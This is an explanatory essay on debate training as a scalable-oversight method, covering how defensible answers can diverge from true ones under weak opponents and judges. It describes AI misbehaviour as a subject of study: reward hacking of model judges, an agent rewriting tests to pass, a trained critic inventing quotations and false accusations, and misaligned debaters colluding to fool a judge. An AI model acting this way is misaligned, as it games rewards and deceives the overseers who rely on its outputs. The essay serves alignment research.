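# Defensible and true answers in AI debate training

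## How debate training works and which part of the debate is kept

Debate training is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers their trainers cannot check unaided. One model, the first debater, proposes an answer, and a second, the opponent, argues against it. A judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The verdict sets the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that earn higher rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to a line of research called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

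### Answers the supervisor cannot check

Irving and colleagues start from how much help a human can give with a task. A human can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. A human can't perform other tasks but can easily recognise when they are done well. For example, a person who can't make a strangely jointed robot do a backflip can still say which of two attempts looked better, and a model can learn from those preferences.

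On some tasks, a human cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle or the subject too unfamiliar. A second model could point out the flaw, but the human may be unable to judge that criticism too, and the criticism may itself have a flaw that someone would need to point out. Continuing this exchange of criticisms to its end produces a debate.

Proponents of debate often compare it to the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a game-playing program far stronger than any human, shows a novice its chosen move, the novice can't assess it. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the reply to that, until the game is over, and then count the score. The comparison makes debate look slightly more reliable than it is, because the rules of Go determine the winner exactly, while a human or language model judging a debate can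 make mistakes.

The same difficulty now arises in a more everyday setting, since developers often use one language model to grade another's outputs, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this tends to lead to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds and exploits systematic errors in its judge, so that its reward rises while its work gets worse. Reward hacking is more severe when the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

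In the August 2026 Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that training can hardly do without a model judge. No program can score writing quality or open-ended research, and a single attempt at a long agentic task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect each generation of models to supply the reward for training the next. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading the outputs.

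### The game of 2018

The original game has two debaters and a human judge, and it runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

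The judge works from instructions in ordinary language, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who heard nothing more would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind. Neither debater may switch answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient objection to Alaska.

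That rule keeps a debate short. The considerations that bear on a holiday form a tree of points and counterpoints too large for any judge to read in full. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both players are strong, each steers towards the point most damaging to the other, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

Debate training depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold only in some settings. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a digit. Two debaters, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the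 liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The debaters were not trained; they chose their pixels by search, with full access to the judge. The result therefore describes near-optimal play against one particular judge and leaves open whether training can produce such play in language.

### Self-play and equilibrium

Debaters are usually trained through self-play, in which a single model, or copies of it, argues both sides. Game-playing programs had already become very strong this way. At the start both sides argue badly, so a slightly better argument is enough to win. As the model gets better at finding flaws and answering criticism, it faces a stronger opponent and needs better arguments to win. Self-play also keeps the two sides roughly equal in ability, which Irving and colleagues wanted because a debater much stronger than its opponent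 might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

Debate training should end at what game theorists call an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the first debater keeps giving a false answer, and the opponent has not yet learned the argument that exposes it. This is not an equilibrium, because the opponent would win more by learning that argument. Once it has, the first debater would win more by switching to an answer without so damaging a reply. If every false answer has a reply that the opponent can find and the judge will accept, and no true answer does, training can settle only on true answers.

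This gives researchers a standard for judging the rules of a debate before training a model with them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a newer set of rules, counts a protocol as successful if the answering model is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues also require that the honest equilibrium exist for debaters with realistic limits on computation, since training will not reach an equilibrium that only an infinitely fast reasoner could play.

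Even a good equilibrium may be hard to reach or maintain. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2018 announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements.

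### The form used in 2026

In the simpler version that Kenton and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, only one debater answers. That debater, Alice, receives a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution ending in a final answer. Her opponent, Bob, writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A longer variant adds a rebuttal from Alice before the verdict. A one-player baseline removes Bob, so the judge decides from Alice's solution alone.

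The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The two debaters share one set of weights, from a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, but have different prompts for their roles. Alone, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the setup is a small-scale version of a weaker supervisor overseeing a stronger system. Both debaters reason in private before they write, and the judge sees only what they choose to present.

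The researchers sample the judge eight times for each debate. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals have a limit of between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. In early trials without a limit, Bob soon won almost every debate simply by writing more.

Each update trains one turn of the debate. The system picks the turn at random, plays the debate once up to that point, then samples several versions of the turn and plays each one out to a verdict. If the turn is the opening, this produces several solutions to the same problem, each with its own critique and votes, and training favours the solutions that won more votes. In the variant with a rebuttal, the opening gets the reward for the whole exchange, so a shaky solution can be rewarded because Alice later defended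 it well.

One of their transcripts shows the mechanism working as intended. The problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. Alice reduces it to a cubic equation that must have three positive roots, derives a lower bound for one quantity, and computes her answer as though the numbers could reach that bound. Bob's critique, limited to 100 words, says that the cubic has only one real root at the bound, so no three positive numbers produce her value. The judge, who had Bob's help in finding the gap, rules against Alice, and she loses reward for a solution that looked complete.

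The debaters' incentives also changed between 2018 and 2026. In the original game, both debaters chose what to argue for and could argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that neither debater was rewarded for fooling the judge. In the newer form, Bob earns reward only from votes against Alice, so when her answer is right, he can earn reward only by fooling the judge. Bob's standard prompt tells him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but he earns no reward for doing so.

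In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) keep the single answer but let the critic agree with it as well as dispute it. They tested how well this protocol labels answers as right or wrong, without training any debaters on those labels, and found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique. They did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

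### Why the rest of the debate is thrown away

Debate training changes a model's weights and uses the debate only to compute the reward. Several well-known techniques also called "debate" involve no training. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judged debate from methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. Even judged debate can happen only at inference time, when a finished model answers a question. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) defines an inference-time protocol as one that uses models without any training for the task.

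After training, a user may not need the debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that at test time "it suffices to stop after step 2", when the debaters have given their answers, though the debaters could still simulate debates to strengthen those answers. Many reinforcement learning methods similarly train an auxiliary network to estimate how well the main model is doing, then discard it once the main model is ready.

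Some early proposals kept running debates after training. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Irving described three ways to use a trained debater. A user could trust its first move, which he called "not the strongest thing you could do"; have the system play out perhaps a thousand debates from the same question and see which answer tends to win; or act as judge and explore the arguments in person, which he found most interesting. He recommended stopping at the first move only to someone who wanted the most efficient autonomous agent possible, and he summed up by saying that at test time "we are also going to debate". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also has the models run the full protocol on each new question, but without human feedback.

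Brown-Cohen and Kenton would use debate only in training. At deployment, they write, "we only keep Alice's first response and throw out everything else". They aim to produce the best possible aligned model for the task, one whose own answers are good, rather than a procedure that improves a mediocre model's answers each time someone asks a question.

They want to be as confident as possible in Alice's solution, so they want Bob to attack it as strongly as possible. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues his case whatever the facts. Even if Bob lies, they would regard the protocol as working correctly, because no user will ever read his critique. He also writes after seeing Alice's solution. They regard this as a conservative feature of the game, because she must write something that will hold up against a critique tailored to it.

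Brown-Cohen and Kenton prefer to use debate in training partly because they worry about what bad rewards teach. They fear that a coding agent rewarded for rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass could pick up a general habit of treating the ends as justifying the means. An opponent that exposes the trick during training stops the reward from reinforcing it. They think running debates only after deployment, to check a model that may already be untrustworthy, is a weaker plan because the verdict is informative only if both sides try their hardest to win, and two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They would train with debate first, then occasionally run a full debate at test time to catch bad behaviour.

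The user receives the direct answer, which is the first debater's opening turn, without any critique. Training shaped that turn through the votes of a judge who had just read an attack on it. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their mathematics problems but deliberately kept them out of the reward, because no such answers exist for the tasks on which people want to use debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates the proposing debater's loss from the measure of success. The loss goes up by one each time the verifier's verdict differs from the label the debater proposed. Training lowers this loss, but success depends on how many proposed labels differ from the true ones, which is also what the user cares about. This leaves open whether the opening answer has been trained to be true or only to be hard to talk the judge out of.

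## What makes an answer defensible, and how that differs from true

An answer is true or false whoever attacks it, but whether it is defensible depends on who attacks it and who judges. Fix a question, an opponent and a judge, and let the first debater give an answer *a*. The win probability of *a*, written W(*a*), is the chance that the judge sides with *a* after the opponent has attacked it. More exactly:

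W(*a*) = the probability that the judge accepts *a* after reading a critique, averaged over the critiques that this opponent might write about *a*.

A defensible answer is one with a high win probability, W. The definition sets no cut-off, and training doesn't need one because it compares answers with each other. "Answer" here means the whole opening turn, including the working, since that is what the opponent attacks and the judge reads. Two solutions that reach the same final number can therefore have different win probabilities.

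### Where truth enters the reward

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's reward depends only on votes, which are a noisy estimate of W(*a*), and on penalties for bad formatting. Truth can affect her reward only by changing W, for example because a false answer gives Bob a mistake to find. Her prompt describes this target accurately: "Your solution must be robust enough to withstand this critique."

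Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made the same separation in a formal model, where one function measures how far an answer deviates from the truth and another sets the debaters' payoffs. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always produces a winning answer with zero deviation. In their simplest version, the question asks for a number between 0 and 1. The debaters take turns revealing facts about the world, and after a fixed number of facts the judge forms a best estimate. Each debater's payoff is the rival's distance from that estimate minus their own, so the true number isn't part of the payoff. The debaters can't lie about the facts and the judge reasons perfectly, but the best strategy is to predict the judge's estimate. If the debate is too short to cover the facts that matter, that estimate may be some way from the truth.

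*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) estimates a quantity very close to W(*a*). For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. They recorded how likely a weaker judge model was to accept the solution after each critique. Averaging these probabilities equally gives the solution's win probability against an ordinary critic, and giving more weight to the most damaging critiques gives its win probability against a stronger one.

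One of their examples shows how much the opponent matters. A programming problem describes a random walk on a star-shaped network with N arms, each M points long, and asks for the expected number of steps before the walker has visited every point. The model chose the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) after checking that it gave the right value, 20, for two arms of length two. The formula is wrong in general. In one critique, the opponent tried several small cases, found no mismatch, and insisted that the formula was wrong anyway. The judge still gave the solution a 0.59 chance of winning. In another, the opponent tried two arms of length one and argued that the formula's 6 should be 4, and the judge gave the solution a 0.0 chance.

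The formula does fail in that case, but the critique's figure is also wrong. The correct figure is 5, because the walker needs one step out, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other point. So the judge rejected a false answer because of a partly false argument.

### True or false, defensible or not

Truth and defensibility can combine in four ways. Irving and colleagues' example of an answer that is both true and defensible is the number of primes in a very large range. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty rounds. If Alice gave the right total, Bob has no winning reply.

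A wrong total is both false and indefensible against any opponent who can keep picking the half that contains the error. The random-walk formula was also false, and it became indefensible once a critic found a case where it failed.

A true answer can be indefensible because the judge won't accept it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If the judge holds a common misconception, a debater may give the right answer and lose to an opponent who repeats the misconception. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players while at OpenAI, described a less obvious problem in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A model may know that a rule of thumb worked on all the data it has seen. That may be a good reason for its answer, but the judge can't confirm it without going through the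 data.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits produced some answers that were false but defensible. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause was a rule that let players reveal only bright pixels. Under that rule, an honest player couldn't expose a false 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

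### Persuasive, sincere and checkable answers

An answer can persuade a judge who hears no opposition without being defensible. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debaters with consultants, models that argue for an answer with no opponent, on reading questions with two possible answers. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters from earlier in training. There was no such gain with more skilled consultants.

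When two consultants argued for the two answers without seeing each other's speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. In that experiment, most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from showing the judge the case for the rival answer rather than from the opponent's rebuttals.

An answer is sincere when the model believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured what language models already believed about a set of subjective questions, then had them argue, and found them more persuasive when they argued for their own view. It is an open question whether this will hold for much more capable models. Even if it does, a model can sincerely believe something false. Self-play is poorly suited to catching such a mistake because both debaters have the same weights and so probably the same false beliefs. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described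 debate as a way to draw out what a model knows. It won't help when a model fails because it lacks knowledge, as when a robot walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are.

A judge can verify a checkable answer without help. If the question asks for the factors of a large number, for example, the judge can multiply the proposed factors. Irving and colleagues write H(q, x) = 1 when the judge accepts answer x to question q, so a checkable question needs only an x for which H(q, x) = 1. If Bob can reply once, Alice needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Such an answer is defensible in the ideal sense, because Alice wins with probability 1 against every possible opponent. The prime count meets the same standard over many rounds, although no judge could verify it directly. In real training, Alice faces only the replies that one particular Bob gives.

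### A toy model

A small model helps to show when training would favour a false answer over a true one. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has four probabilities:

- *f* is the chance that the opponent finds the real flaw in the false answer.
- *u* is the chance that the judge accepts the flaw as real once the opponent has pointed it out.
- *sT* is the chance that a spurious critique sinks the true answer.
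- *sF* is the chance that a spurious critique sinks the false answer.

*f* and *u* are separate in the model because finding a flaw and getting a judge to accept it are different skills. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with access to the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. In their transcripts, Bob also made spurious critiques. For instance, he would complain that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex, which sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

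A true answer has no real flaw to find, so only a spurious critique can sink it:

W(true) = 1 − *sT*

A false answer has to survive both the real flaw and any spurious criticism. If these two risks are independent,

W(false) = (1 − *fu*)(1 − *sF*)

Suppose that *sT* = 0.20, *sF* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.9. The results then depend on the opponent's skill as follows.

| Chance that the opponent finds the flaw (*f*) | False answer wins | True answer wins |
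|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 80% |
| 0.175 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 80% |

The true answer is a much better choice against an opponent who nearly always finds the flaw. Once *f* falls below about 0.175, the false answer does better, even though neither answer has changed.

A weak opponent alone does not make lying advantageous in this model. Suppose a spurious critique is equally likely to defeat either answer, so that *sT* and *sF* have the same value *s*. Then W(false) = (1 − *fu*)(1 − *s*), which can never exceed W(true) = 1 − *s*. The two answers tie if the opponent never finds the flaw, and the true answer does better if the opponent sometimes finds it and the judge sometimes accepts the criticism. A first debater who knows the truth therefore never does worse by stating it. For a false answer to do better, either the truth must be harder to defend or the model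 must not know the truth.

The true answer might be harder to defend because it needs a long or unfamiliar explanation, which gives the opponent more to criticize. With *f* at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the true answer regains the lead if *sT* drops below about 0.14, so fairly small differences in how judges react to bad criticism can determine which answer leads.

A model that doesn't know the truth can make an honest attempt, which may be wrong, or give a false answer whose flaw is hard to find. Let *s* be 0.1 for every answer, and suppose an honest attempt is right 30% of the time and otherwise contains a flaw that the opponent finds half the time. The honest attempt wins about 62% of debates, while a false answer whose flaw the opponent finds only 5% of the time wins about 86%. The reward favours the false answer even though true answers are no harder to defend than false ones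 in this example.

Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence of how large these effects are in practice. Moving from consultancy to debate cut false positives, wrong answers that the judge accepted, by 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 percentage points with three different judges. False negatives, right answers that the judge rejected, changed by less than 3 points with each judge. In the toy model's terms, the critics lowered W(false) much more than W(true). But nobody had trained those critics to win, and training may raise *sT*. Kenton and colleagues found that with a weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem.

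### The hardest falsehood to refute

The toy model so far has a single false answer with a fixed *f*. Most questions have many false answers, and the opponent will find the flaw in some more easily than in others. Training reinforces whichever answers win, so the false answers that matter most are those that are hardest to refute.

Suppose that *f* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the false answers to a question, with the other numbers as in the table. The average false answer wins about 52% of the time, compared with 80% for the true answer. But if the model can choose from twenty false answers, the hardest to refute has an *f* of about 0.05 on average and wins about 91% of the time. Even with only five to choose from, the best one wins about 81% of the time. An evaluation that tested the opponent on typical wrong answers would give reassuring results and fail to detect this problem.

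Irving and colleagues allowed for this kind of selection in the digit experiment. They ran a separate debate for each of the nine wrong digits the liar could claim, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. The honest player therefore beat even the best available lie on 88.9% of images.

The calculation assumes that the model can identify which falsehoods are hard to refute. A model that can't will only average 52% with falsehoods, and does better with the true answer if it has it. The digit players could try every lie on the judge. Arcadia Alignment also selected answers question by question, using the judge's scores for those same answers. On ten programming questions with no critic, this raised the win rate while accuracy fell. A language model facing a new question has no such scores, so it would have to learn from other questions what answers that opponents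 fail to refute have in common.

Some evidence suggests that such lessons transfer. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, models trained on correct answers did much worse on unseen problems than on the training problems. For models rewarded by a judge with no opponent, the gap in reward between the two sets grew much less. The researchers think this is because a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. The experiment shows models learning what a judge will accept. Learning what an opponent will miss could be harder, because the opponent keeps changing in self-play.

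### Why only differences in win probability matter

Training compares a group of answers to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely.

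Suppose a judge votes eight times on each of four answers, and the shares of votes in favour are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so training favours the first two answers. If a harsher judge gives every answer two fewer favourable votes, the shares fall to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average falls to 0.25, but each answer is still the same distance from it, so the update is the same. A judge who rejects everything slightly more often therefore need not change what the model learns. If the judge instead rejects one in ten of the answers it would otherwise have accepted, the differences shrink a little but the order stays the same.

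This fails if the judge rejects nearly everything, because most answers then get no votes and training has little to compare. It also fails if the extra rejections don't fall on true and false answers alike. For example, a judge who becomes harsher only towards true answers, perhaps because their explanations are longer, raises *sT* and moves the target. Within these limits, a first debater can improve while its judge makes as many mistakes as before. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point and adds that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

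Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for training with unreliable rewards. They define J as the rate at which right answers earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong answers do. In debate training, this is the average W of the true answers the model produces minus the average W of the false ones. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, their equation for how it changes during GRPO training is

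d*p*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. When J is positive, errors in the reward slow learning down but don't change where it ends. The researchers also trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

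The equation also has no term for answers the model never produces. If *p* is 1, nothing changes, even if the true answer would have done well in a debate.

The equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to earn the reward, but training favours the ones that earn it more often. With the numbers from the toy model, J starts at 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28, and training pushes the model towards the truth. But the hardest falsehood has a higher W than the truth. If the model keeps producing it and training continues for long enough, it becomes more common relative to every other answer. Once it makes up most of the remaining wrong answers, J is 0.80 − 0.91 = −0.11. Accuracy would therefore rise at first and fall later, even if the judge and the opponent stayed the same.

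Random errors are much less dangerous. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code while sometimes inverting the rewards for a whole group of answers to the same problem. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected update is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, so it has the right direction as long as *p* is below one half. In their main experiment, inverting 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow larger losses. At 40%, performance fell substantially. Inverting the rewards of 10% of individual answers gave a final score about two points lower than inverting 10% of whole groups, but this comparison rests on only a few runs.

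Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this does not represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. Debate has such a blind spot when the opponent regularly fails to refute a particular false answer. The model then earns the same undeserved reward each time it gives that answer, so further training reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

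## When winning requires the truth, and what a limited opponent changes

The argument for debate training is that, under the right conditions, no false answer can do well for long. It rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim in 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the toy model, these conditions are that the opponent finds the flaw in nearly every false answer (*f* is close to 1), the judge nearly always accepts it (*u* is close to 1), and spurious critiques rarely defeat a true answer (*sT* is close to 0). True answers then nearly always win and false ones nearly always lose, so an answer is defensible exactly when it is true.

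If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They also hope that ordinary training methods would come close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) explains that the original debate proposal has the judge vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, however good their other arguments are. If lies are also easier to refute than truths, the best debaters never lie, and the judge can treat one side's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other side's position. This inference is less reliable when the debater who failed is less skilled.

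### Why a short debate can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues support the central claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question and the debate and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. H's running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

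Suppose that Alice makes one statement, *x*, about a question *q*, and Bob makes one reply, *y*. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when this is true:

there is an *x* such that for all *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

"There is an *x*" represents Alice's turn, and "for all *y*" represents Bob's. A longer debate adds more of these phrases, alternating between the players. Alice has a winning strategy if the whole formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false. When both play perfectly, the judge can therefore tell whether the formula is true from who wins.

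More turns let the judge settle harder questions. A judge who hears nothing can settle only problems that are quick to solve, a class called P. After one statement from Alice, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a quick judge for which perfect play gives the right answer.

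The proof is one line because it relies on a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula with a quick H. A long computation shows the idea behind that result. Alice claims that a program started in one state reaches another after 1,024 steps. The rules also require her to state what the memory contains at step 512. If her claim about the whole run is false, her claim about at least one half of it is false too. Bob names that half, Alice states its midpoint, and they continue. After ten choices by Bob, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check directly. A run twice as long needs only one more round.

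### Counting the primes below 16

The prime-counting debate works the same way, as a small example shows. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In every round, her counts for the two halves of the disputed range must add up to her previous claim.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
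| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but every split would still have left Bob at least one half to challenge.

The judge has to check only four additions and one number. Bob's job is much harder, because he has to know which half is wrong, which generally means counting primes himself. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps (about a quadrillion), and the theorem doesn't account for this computation.

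The debate also works only because Alice must stand by her earlier numbers. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to commit to a false digit in advance and instead won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit.

### What the argument assumes

For winning to require the truth, five things have to hold:

1. The judge is reliable about the small claim on which the debate ends.
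2. The debate has enough rounds to reach that claim.
3. The first debater is free to choose any answer.
4. The opponent finds a winning reply whenever one exists.
5. Training brings both players to equilibrium.

Real judges often fail the first condition, since people and language models both misjudge even short arguments.

The third condition matters because many debate experiments assign the sides. One debater must then defend a false answer, and the results show how well it can do so but not whether it would have chosen that answer. In the form of debate that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice can choose her answer and Bob can't. That is enough for the argument, because developers keep Alice's answer.

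Kovařík and Carey studied the second condition in their model of debaters who reveal facts one at a time. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, debate finds the truth, because either player can reveal everything relevant without the other's help. If it depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as possible. For instance, suppose the question is whether all eleven parts of a machine are flawless. They are, but the judge thinks any unseen part is almost certainly flawed. An honest debater with ten turns can show only ten flawless parts, so the judge still believes the answer is no, and the dishonest debater can win by talking about something else.

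They describe two other kinds of question on which debate goes badly. In the first, each new fact reverses the conclusion, as when the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even. A judge who expects no more faults will swing confidently from one answer to the other until the debate stops. In the second, a dishonest debater can stall by raising an alarming fact that the honest debater needs one or more turns to show is harmless. Questions are easier when each new fact matters much less than the one before, because debate then comes close to the truth well before the debaters have revealed everything.

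Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the answer. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### Replies that exist but that nobody finds

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In the theorem, Alice's answer has to survive every possible reply *y*, but in training it has to survive only the replies her actual opponent would produce, and he may never find one that wins.

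A debater can win with a false claim if the opponent cannot find the refutation. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob replies that 83 is a factor, and the judge confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Bob had to try at most 23 primes to find 83. Now suppose the number is the product of two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each. A computer can still check a proposed factor in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find one. Alice wins because Bob cannot find a factor, even though one exists and would persuade any judge immediately.

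Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding any, so a judge who ran one would catch Alice if she claimed the number had none. She can avoid this by claiming instead that the number has no factor below a limit just above the smaller prime. No known quick test settles that claim.

Alice might know that her claim is false, because she made the number by multiplying the two primes. Or she might have searched for a factor, found none and drawn the wrong conclusion. Her reward is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the claim were true, so it doesn't train her to prefer true claims of this kind to false ones. In the second case, she could truthfully say that she has found no factor, but she will lose reward if the judge prefers a definite answer.

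The prime-counting debate also fails when Bob is weak. Suppose he can't count primes and challenges one half at random each round. If Alice has counted one prime too many and keeps the error in a single place, he has a one in two chance each round of picking the half that contains it. In the four-round debate about numbers below 16, he catches her one time in sixteen. In the twenty rounds needed for a range of a million, he catches her about once in a million debates. A wrong total is then almost perfectly defensible, even though the rules and the judge haven't changed.

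In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues after the paper came out, one commenter observed that debaters who start with the same public information can still gain private information through computation. If Alice runs a long calculation before the debate and Bob can't repeat it in time, she is free to lie about the result. Later protocols are designed to limit how much work the honest side has to do. A similar problem can arise when a long argument contains an error that neither debater can locate.

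### Opponents of unequal strength

Self-play gives both debaters the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee they can argue their sides equally well. A model that can easily multiply two primes may not be able to factor the product. In the online discussion, one of the paper's authors said he expected a single model to have different abilities on different sides of an argument, so he didn't think shared weights were a large advantage.

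Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. Bob could then see that Alice knew her claim was false. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would still need an argument that the judge could follow. In the factoring example, he might find one by reading the primes from Alice's activations. If she had made an honest mistake, her activations would not reveal the truth to him.

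Kovařík and Carey suggest studying unequal debaters by giving two copies of the same program different amounts of computing time. They expect the stronger copy to win sometimes even when the weaker has the better case, and a losing player to complicate the debate on purpose, as human Go players do. Similarly, Irving and colleagues argue that when rewards depend only on who wins, a debater who is behind has little to lose from a gamble, so it may search for a subtle but valid objection or try something misleading.

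### Close to equilibrium

No real system plays perfectly, so behaviour near the equilibrium is what matters in practice. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters there will try to be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not deliberately misleading the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument".

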